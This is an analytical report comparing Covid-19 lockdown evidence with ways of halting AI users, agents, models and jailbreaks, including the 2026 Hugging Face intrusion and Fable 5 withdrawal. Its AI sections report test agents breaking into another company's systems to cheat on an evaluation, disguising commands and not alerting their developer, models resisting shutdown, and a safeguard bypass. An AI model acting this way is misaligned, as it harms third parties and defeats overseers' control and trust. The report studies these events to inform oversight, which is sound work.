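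A weaker lockdown may not even stop infections from rising. During England's second lockdown, in November 2020, schools and some workplaces stayed open and R was 0.88. Knock and colleagues estimated that R would have been about 1.05 without the immunity acquired in the first wave. The effect of an order thus depends on how strict it is, what other measures are in force and what people would have done anyway.

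### The cost of a week's delay

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), its chair, Heather Hallett, described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The Inquiry concluded that the governments were right to impose the lockdown but should have done so a week earlier, which it said would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020.

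That number comes from the model by Knock and colleagues. They estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and that locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800.

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote that the Inquiry had overstated its confidence by saying that modelling had "established" the figure. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the earlier scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah conceded on the Inquiry's behalf that "established" was too definite, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

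The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by doing everything a week late, including asking people to keep apart. It does not show how many lives an earlier order alone would have saved if the voluntary measures had started when they did.

Arnold and colleagues also moved both steps forward by a week. They estimated that this would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. With their growth factor of 1.21 a day, cases multiply by about 3.8 in a week, so acting a week earlier prevents about 74% of cases. Cases fall much more slowly under lockdown than they rise beforehand, so it takes about five weeks of lockdown to undo one week of early growth.

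Extending a lockdown achieves less than starting it sooner. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by early December, while starting it one week earlier would have prevented 23,000 by July. They also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

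### Whether lighter measures could have been enough

The Inquiry did not conclude that governments should lock down readily. In the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She thought the governments had no choice but to lock down by 23 March, but only because of their own earlier failures, including an inadequate system for testing and tracing, which made a national lockdown more likely.

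The growth factors allow a rough check on this claim. If voluntary distancing had begun a week earlier and had the same effect, cases on the day of the lockdown would have been about 60% lower. But they would still have been growing by 6% a day, and about 16 days later they would have reached the level at which the government actually locked down. On these figures, lighter measures alone would only have postponed the need for a lockdown. If Wood's dates are right, however, the lighter measures were already sufficient, and starting them earlier would have avoided many deaths without compulsion.

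Ministers had little chance to find out which was true. In the data that Arnold and colleagues used, the effect of voluntary distancing appeared only between 20 and 23 March, just as the government decided on a lockdown. With sixteen more days, the government could have seen whether the measures were working, and Hallett thinks earlier action would have achieved at least that.

Scotland and England followed different policies in the autumn of 2020. Scotland responded to outbreaks quickly with strict local measures. Cases there grew more gradually than in the rest of the UK, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. England limited gatherings to six people in September and introduced local tiers of restrictions in October. Knock and colleagues found that these measures reduced transmission in most regions but didn't bring R below 1. A national lockdown followed in November.

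Hallett believes a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September or early October might have made England's November lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Northern Ireland's experience suggests that such a measure has to last long enough to work. Its government let restrictions lapse for a week in the middle of its circuit breaker, and cases rose by 25%, although the timing alone does not prove that the lapse caused the rise.

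Scotland's success was also temporary. The more transmissible Alpha variant spread through all four nations at the end of 2020, and the UK returned to lockdown in January 2021. Quick, local action is still the best evidence from the UK that a government can sometimes avoid a general order, provided it knows where the outbreaks are. In an article carried by allAfrica, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse goes further than the Inquiry and argues that the UK's heavy use of lockdowns was a failure of public health policy. He says the choice was never simply between harsher restrictions and more deaths, because there were other ways to protect people.

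### Compliance and "pandemic fatigue"

The instruction to stay at home was easy to understand, and people in the UK largely followed it at first. Knock and colleagues cite mobility data showing that movement fell to a similar level across England during the first lockdown. Transmission was also similar in every region, even though the epidemic had started about two weeks earlier in London and the South East.

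Later rules were harder to follow. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, people struggled to keep track of complex regulations that differed between the four nations and sometimes between neighbouring areas. Confusion between advice and law undermined compliance and made some rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. Reports that ministers and advisers had broken the rules also damaged public confidence.

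These problems are different from pandemic fatigue, the idea that people follow restrictions less closely over time simply because they are tired of them. The weaker results of England's second lockdown are not clear evidence of fatigue, because the rules were looser and the government allowed more people to be at school or work.

Wood found some evidence against fatigue with the rules. Infections appear to have started falling before the second and third lockdowns, as well as the first. This suggests that nearly a year into the pandemic, many people were still reducing their contacts in response to milder rules or rising danger. But infection data cannot show whether fewer people obeyed particular rules, so some fatigue remains possible.

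### The harm and who bore it

Hallett concludes that the lockdowns saved lives but left "lasting scars". They halted ordinary childhood, delayed the diagnosis and treatment of other illnesses, worsened inequality and harmed mental health. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments had examined these effects closely enough beforehand, especially those on disadvantaged people and children.

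Restrictions can do unintended harm, such as delaying health care. The English rules let people leave home for medical help, but the "Stay at Home" message discouraged some from seeking it. *Regional excess mortality during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic in five European countries* (Konstantinoudis, Cameletti and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found that contacts with family doctors and other primary care in the UK fell after the first lockdown began and stayed below their earlier level. Fear of infection and pressure on hospitals probably contributed too. In March 2026 the UK government told Parliament that the pandemic's effect on hospital waiting lists was still a long-term problem (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

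Care-home residents faced some of the strictest limits on contact. The Inquiry's October 2026 report on social care found that restrictions on visits did "immense" harm (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*). The benefit may have been small. Knock and colleagues estimated that halving residents' contact with the general population would not have changed care-home deaths much, although their model matched the actual pattern of those deaths imperfectly. By then the virus was spreading inside the homes, and hospitals had discharged some patients to them without testing them.

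Closing schools harmed children, and the people it protected were mainly older. In England, deaths in 2020 exceeded the average of the previous five years by about 68,000, and people aged 80 or over accounted for 61% of the excess. Among people under 40, there were about 1,700 fewer deaths than average. Closures helped to reduce transmission. Murphy and colleagues found strong evidence of an effect in more than half of 104 studies. But some schools that stayed open with distancing and masks had little transmission, even when the virus was common in the surrounding community, so closing schools was not always the only option.

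The Bank of England estimated that the economic disruption was the worst in the UK for about 300 years. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, compare the economic cost with the lives saved by all the UK's restrictions together. They subtract the UK's recorded deaths from an early prediction of 500,000 deaths with minimal restrictions, which leaves about 300,000 lives saved at most. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million years. They put the cost at £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost output, or about £330,000 per year of life. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, usually accepts no more than £30,000.

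The estimate overstates the number of lives the restrictions saved, because people would have saved some of them through their own caution. It also overstates the cost of the restrictions, because some losses would have happened anyway, and it may count some losses twice, since the government borrowed partly to replace lost incomes. Sweden's economy shrank by 2.9% in 2020 without a full lockdown, while the UK's shrank by 9.9%. If the UK would have suffered Sweden's loss in any case, removing that loss cuts the estimated cost by about 30%, which still leaves it at about eight times the usual limit. The calculation cannot separate the cost of the stay-at-home order from the cost of closing businesses.

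Wood and colleagues also worry about deaths from later poverty. After the 2008 financial crisis and the government's response to it, the life-expectancy gap between the least deprived tenth of areas and the rest widened by an average of seven to nine weeks per person. Across the UK population, that amounts to 9 to 12 million lost years of life, at least three times as many as they think the Covid-19 restrictions could have saved. No one knows whether the 2020 shock will have similar effects. The link between the 2008 crisis and these losses is also uncertain, and some researchers have found that recessions save lives in the short term.

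The balance was worse in poorer countries. More than a third of households in low- and middle-income countries stopped working during lockdowns, according to a survey cited by Paul and colleagues. Uganda closed its schools for longer than any other country, and Honduras closed its schools for almost two years. Paul and colleagues contrast them with Tanzania and Nicaragua, which had few restrictions and no evident catastrophe, though neither has reliable death figures. Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that poorer countries have younger populations, so a lockdown can prevent fewer deaths, and their households are less able to survive weeks without income.

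## Can dangerous AI systems or users be singled out from the rest?

In an epidemic, officials isolate infected people. AI has no single equivalent of the infected person, because the danger can come from a user, a running agent, a version of a model, or a technique for getting around safeguards. Companies can often cut off a user or an agent after suspicious activity. Isolating one copy of a flawed model achieves little, because every other copy has the same flaw. Isolation also cannot prevent harm done before anyone notices the danger, which may be most of the harm if the first act is severe.

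### The misusing user

Banning a user who misuses a hosted model is the closest AI counterpart to isolating a patient. Providers look for such users by checking people's requests and the model's outputs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, cites a Chinese technical document with an unusually exact rule that providers suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Such a rule allows a few bad requests before the provider suspends the user, which may be reasonable for offensive text but not for help with a weapon.

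A Covid test detects a virus whatever the patient's intentions, but whether a request to an AI model is misuse often depends on the user's purpose, and an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, encountered this problem when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its staff sent records of the attack to leading hosted models for analysis, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. The company did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

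A provider can get round this problem by identifying trustworthy users instead of dangerous ones. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. This is closer to a stay-at-home order with exemptions for essential workers than to quarantine, because everyone outside the programme remains restricted without having done anything wrong. This approach also requires the provider to know relevant facts about its customers. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so a restriction on foreign nationals ended access for everyone.

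A quarantine order applies to a person whose whereabouts officials usually know, but a ban on an AI user applies to an account. The user can open another account, borrow a colleague's or move to a rival service. If an open-weight model can do the task, the user can run it privately, without a provider monitoring its use.

### The running agent

An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's output. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program, which has access to the account, sends the email. Whoever controls the program can therefore stop the agent by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses), closing its account or cutting its connection.

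These methods have the advantage of not depending on the model's cooperation, since models don't reliably follow instructions to shut down. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those experiments used artificial situations, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted about 16% of the time.

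Software can monitor an agent's actions and sometimes catch a violation before it occurs. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average three to four steps in advance. Such a monitor would be better than most medical tests, because it would let operators isolate an agent before it did any harm. But agents often go wrong gradually, through steps that each look sensible, and a monitor that works in one study may miss other kinds of failure.

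Stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. It may already have scheduled tasks, sent instructions to other systems or completed trades that are hard to reverse. If parts of the system run on several companies' machines, halting one can leave the others running.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows both the value and the limits of isolating agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them came into contact through a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

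Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff closed the routes of entry, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had stopped it on its own systems and begun containment before the two companies made contact.

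Hugging Face thus did what doctors did when they isolated SARS patients by their symptoms. It did not need to identify the model, judge whether it was generally dangerous or shut down any other AI service. But the agents had been moving through its systems over a weekend, and the attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face could also protect only itself. OpenAI later found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

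The agents' own messages would have been the earliest warning. According to Axios, investigators found only a handful of agents whose output mentioned the possibility of alerting OpenAI, and none of them did. Some agents also disguised the commands they were running, which altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. Contact tracers face a similar difficulty when patients decline to name their contacts, but patients usually cannot alter their own test results.

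### The model version

If the fault is in a model's weights, isolating one running copy does little good. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and finds that one of them gives dangerous advice in certain circumstances. Switching off that copy removes one ten-thousandth of the danger, because the other 9,999 will do the same. Keeping the copies apart would not help either, because they all have the fault from the start. This is the main difference between AI and an infectious disease, in which most people start out healthy and separation keeps them that way.

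A better comparison is the grounding of one type of aircraft, which is selective in the same way as withdrawing one version of an AI model. In 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every aircraft of that type, including those that had flown safely, while other types kept flying.

Because copies of a model are identical, a developer can test one and learn about all of them, whereas a health service in a pandemic has to test each person. The developer can also repair a hosted model for every user at once.

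That advantage holds only for copies in the same conditions, because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's test ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the model needed isolating when it ran without its usual safeguards in a test environment that failed to contain it, but the same weights might have been acceptable in ordinary use.

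OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened the controls on its research infrastructure, which slowed its work somewhat. Withdrawing an internal prototype is comparatively easy because no customers depend on it.

This kind of isolation does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. A dangerous open-weight model can therefore be kept from users only before publication. After that, the remaining options are to pursue individuals who misuse it and to protect likely targets.

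Outsiders may struggle to verify that a company has destroyed a model, even if it never published the weights, whereas health officials can check on someone in quarantine by visiting them. People can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. Perez describes US Federal Trade Commission orders requiring the photo service Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from people's images. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied.

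### The jailbreak technique

A jailbreak is more like a strain of virus than an infected patient, because many users can apply the same technique to many copies of a model. A developer usually learns of a jailbreak from a researcher, a customer or its own monitoring. The developer can then train a safety classifier to recognise and block the technique. If this works, it is the most selective response available, because it leaves other uses of the model unaffected.

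Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. After the US government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked it and returned the model to general use on 1 July.

A classifier aimed at one technique may miss a variation, much as a vaccine against one strain may give little protection against the next. Developers cannot train a classifier on a technique that its users keep secret, and a jailbreak blocked on one company's model may still work on another's. A broader classifier would catch more variations but also block more legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered. Health officials face the same choice when they decide how widely to define an exposed contact.

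### The share of harm before detection

In a disease, θ is the share of transmission that isolation comes too late to prevent or never reaches. Most AI harm does not reproduce in this way. Fraud against one victim does not cause another fraud, so the threshold of 1/R0 has no direct meaning. But θ can still stand for the share of harm that a user or system does before anyone flags it. Let H be the total harm if nobody intervenes, and let ε be the proportion of later harm that separation prevents. The harm that remains is:

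Remaining harm = H × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

This has the same form as the formula for isolation, with H in place of R0. If separation is perfect, the remaining harm is θ × H. Targeting is then enough only if that harm is below a tolerable level, T, so θ must be less than T/H. The share that can go undetected therefore shrinks as the possible harm grows.

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, separation is perfect, nothing spreads from one case to another, and society will tolerate £10,000 of harm from each case.

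| Invented case | Harm if nobody acts (H) | Share before detection (θ) | Harm despite perfect separation | Is targeting enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud, detected early | £100,000 | 5% | £5,000 | Yes |
| Small fraud, detected late | £100,000 | 40% | £40,000 | No |
| Large cyberattack, detected early | £10 million | 1% | £100,000 | No |
| One irreversible act | £10 million | 100% | £10 million | No |

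Targeting fails in the second case because detection comes too late. In the third, the attack is caught after doing only 1% of its potential harm, but that is still ten times the tolerable amount. In the last case, the harm is complete before anyone can respond, so banning the user or shutting down the agent only prevents a repeat. Perez gives a milder example, in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

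Protection against this kind of harm has to work before there is a known case, so it must apply to people and systems that have done nothing wrong, but it can stop short of a halt. A provider can run a classifier on every request, require human approval for irreversible actions or limit what agents can access, much as Taiwan used masks and physical distancing alongside quarantine. A high θ becomes an argument for withholding a model or halting a whole class only if such measures are too weak.

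θ is also hard to estimate. Epidemiologists can estimate it from the first few hundred cases of a new disease, and AI providers can probably do something similar for common misuse, using their records of requests and bans. This method won't work for catastrophes, because nobody would let a few hundred happen to learn how many come without warning. A decline in minor incidents would not be conclusive either. Perez, drawing on earlier work by Carlsmith, points out that a more capable system might misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught, so fewer recorded incidents could mean that the danger has become less visible.

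The argument for an AI lockdown assumes that AI is still at the stage a pandemic is in before tests are available. That assumption is therefore most plausible for rare and severe harm, and much less plausible for everyday misuse, where providers already detect and ban users.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study offers the broadest evidence on whether anyone interrupts AI harm in practice. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded every incident independently, under rules he had fixed beforehand. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

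In 972 of these incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing it after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. A technical mechanism inside the system did so in only 32.

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, someone could have stopped it but did not. The other 632 cases lacked either the legal or institutional authority to use an existing technical means (506) or the technology itself (126). These proportions varied greatly with the type of harm and how independently the system acted.

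| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

*The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways.*

For most of these harms, then, better detection alone would not have been enough, because nobody had the authority to act on it. Agentic systems, such as self-driving cars and robots, were different. In a fatal crash in 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The car's makers lacked technology to detect the hazard in real time, which would have been the equivalent of a test.

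Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of incidents where agentic systems did harm, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. A system resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. But the database snapshot dates from May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems.

The 80% figure is not an estimate of θ for AI in general, because the database collects things that went wrong and prevented harms are less likely to appear in it. The database also favours recent and visible incidents, such as deepfakes. A stop can also come late, so the incidents with a stop may still include a great deal of harm.

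The finding about missing authority is less secure than the finding that stops are rare. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on the feasibility of a stop in only about 60%. Perez has no measure of agreement on whether authority or technology was missing. His rules also classified harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Giving that limit more weight would move many cases from missing authority to missing technology. Perez himself rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

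### Agents that affect one another

The comparison with an epidemic becomes more literal when agents exchange messages or files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's unsafe course of action as an infection. The paper comes from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent and was partly motivated by the OpenAI incident.

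In their model, an agent can go wrong spontaneously (mutation), pick up an unsafe plan from another agent (contagion), or return to safe behaviour (recovery). The infection is in the agent's context, meaning the instructions, messages and earlier work that the model is processing, and does not change the weights. Unlike a flaw in the weights, it can affect one copy and not another, so isolating or resetting an individual agent makes sense. However, a reset gives no immunity, and the agent can pick up the same plan again.

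The simplest version of the model has its own reproduction number:

R0 = d × q

If an affected agent passes unsafe work to an average of d other agents before it recovers or someone contains it, and each recipient adopts that work with probability q, then it affects an average of dq others. As with a disease, the threshold for an outbreak is 1. Faster detection lowers d, and training agents to reject unsafe plans lowers q.

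Wu and colleagues tested something close to q. They built 20 tasks in which an agent could take a prohibited action and ran them under three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct malicious request, or another agent's unfinished harmful work with an instruction to continue it. In the main experiment, on four models, agents did harm in 0–5% of legitimate tasks and 40–95% of inherited ones. Inherited work also led to more harm than a direct request for the same thing. For one DeepSeek model, the rates were 5% for legitimate tasks, 40% for direct requests and 85% for inherited work.

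An agent that looks safe on its own may thus be very susceptible to other agents, and a safety test that uses only ordinary tasks could miss this. If the measured rates were good estimates of q, an outbreak would grow once agents passed their unsafe work to an average of only 2.5 others each with the lowest rate, or just over one with the highest. The estimates may be poor because the unsafe work was synthetic, produced by a model with weakened safeguards, and real messages between agents could be more or less persuasive. Each model also attempted each task only once under each condition.

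Wu and colleagues did not measure spread beyond a single recipient, estimate R0 or measure recovery. In a follow-up with incomplete histories, the DeepSeek model did no harm in any of 60 trials, but it also completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved. These unfinished trials do not show that the model recovered.

The rate of spontaneous failure is also uncertain. A model that took no harmful actions in 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate would matter across many agents. If one agent in 10,000 went wrong spontaneously and a company ran 30,000 independent agents, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 95%.

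Epidemic models may also fit AI agents poorly. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which alarm spread among AI agents in an evacuation shelter. The study fitted two standard epidemic models, one in which recovered agents become resistant and one in which they can become alarmed again. Neither model reproduced the whole course of the alarm with a single transmission rate and a single recovery rate. Alarm in a simulated crowd is different from an unsafe plan, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on R0 before anyone has measured it in a working system.

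Contact between agents is nevertheless easier to control than contact between people. Wu and colleagues found that, in one public testing tool, environments that appeared separate could exchange information over a shared network. Disabling the receiving environment's network access blocked the transfer, and the environment could still run tasks locally. If agents have no need to cooperate, a company can keep all of them apart with little disruption, which was never true of a human population. Isolation is more disruptive when agents are meant to work together. Earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite found that defences against the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at cooperating.

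Removing one channel may not be enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents' message board was wiped and then rebuilt. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents in separate test environments used the board throughout the week of 7–13 July.

All of those agents belonged to OpenAI, which could in principle monitor and stop them all. Agents from different companies are harder to trace. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems under one organisation's control from shared platforms with agreed rules and from the open internet, which has no central authority. They warn that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single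 organisation's controls can address. A company that finds an unsafe agent of its own can shut it down, but it may be unable to find out which other companies' agents have already received the unsafe agent's messages, or to require anyone to isolate them.

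## What happened when deployed AI models were withdrawn or held back?

The best-known AI halts of 2025 and 2026 each applied to one model, or to two versions of the same model, and left the company's other models in use. Companies decided on most of these halts themselves. The most disruptive one followed a US government order that covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone.

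### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones.

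Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

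On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

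By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, little more than three days after Fable 5 became public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its other models would stay available. These included Claude Opus 4.8, which many customers could use instead.

### Two accounts of the danger

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic. The government sent its letter privately, and officials have explained it mainly through the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave an early account on X. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

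Other officials criticized Anthropic more harshly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official complaining about the company's conduct and reports that the bypass gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to IAPP, a privacy association, a White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after hours of begging. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

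Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. S&P Global reports no technical findings from the hearing.

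Anthropic initially said, on 12 June, that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June the company had reviewed Amazon's report in more detail and acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities described in the report. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

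The two sides therefore disagree about whether the technique unlocked Fable 5's most dangerous abilities or only routine work that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. The public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon had unlocked the model's full abilities.

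But Anthropic itself showed Moussouris the report and ran the comparison with other models. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, and someone else might have taken the technique further.

If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal barely hindered attackers, who could get the same help from models still on the market. As of 12 June, the company knew of no harm from any bypass of Fable 5. Nobody knows how many attacks the withdrawal prevented, if any.

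### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, but a rule about location is much easier to apply than one about nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish in real time between a French engineer in Boston and her American colleague, since both connect from the same place and may pay with the same company card.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes another difficulty, which is that many people reach a model through another company's software. Suppose a US bank has built Fable 5 into a tool for 1,000 employees, 60 of whom are foreign nationals. Anthropic sees that requests come from the bank's account, but not who typed them. To keep serving the other 940, Anthropic would need the bank to check its employees' nationality and block the 60, and every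 other business customer would have to do the same.

With more time, some of this might have been possible, since employers routinely check their workers' immigration status. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving businesses that certified who was using the model. But the order took effect at once and a mistake could have been a crime, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

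Even a perfect separation of users by nationality would have cut off the wrong people. The stated danger was that someone would use the jailbreak to attack computer systems. An American criminal who knew the jailbreak would have kept access, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost it. A quarantine order is based on evidence that a person was exposed, but nationality does not suggest that someone knows a jailbreak or intends to use one.

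Nationality makes more sense as a criterion if the government was mainly worried about foreign states. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. A foreign developer could also use the model's answers to train a copy.

This suspicion had some history. Herrera and Nolan write that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, and that nobody raised Chinese access during the talks about Fable 5.

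Even so, a ban on all foreigners is a very broad response to a concern about a few countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from specific countries, such as Russia and China. The order also shut out allied governments and companies.

Two weeks later, Lutnick largely dropped nationality as the criterion for access to Mythos 5. In a letter of 26 June, he lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access now depended on whether the government had approved the organisation. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and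 federal agencies were on the list.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, partly because the approved organisations defend critical infrastructure and partly because its return was much easier to arrange. It had a short list of known customers, so the government could approve them by name. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no one could vet them individually. Before Fable 5 could return, the government had to be satisfied that the model was acceptable for anyone to use.

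### From a whole model to one behaviour

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, so the restriction now applies to one kind of behaviour instead of the whole model. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

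But the classifier also flags more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a jailbreak has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. It had already made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

False alarms add up quickly when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of every 10 million requests use the technique, and that the classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one flagged request in 1,000 would be misuse. Very few of the people quarantined for SARS in Taiwan turned out to have it either, but a flagged user only gets an answer from a weaker model, which is a far lighter burden than 10 days at home.

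The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may draw attention to the account. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

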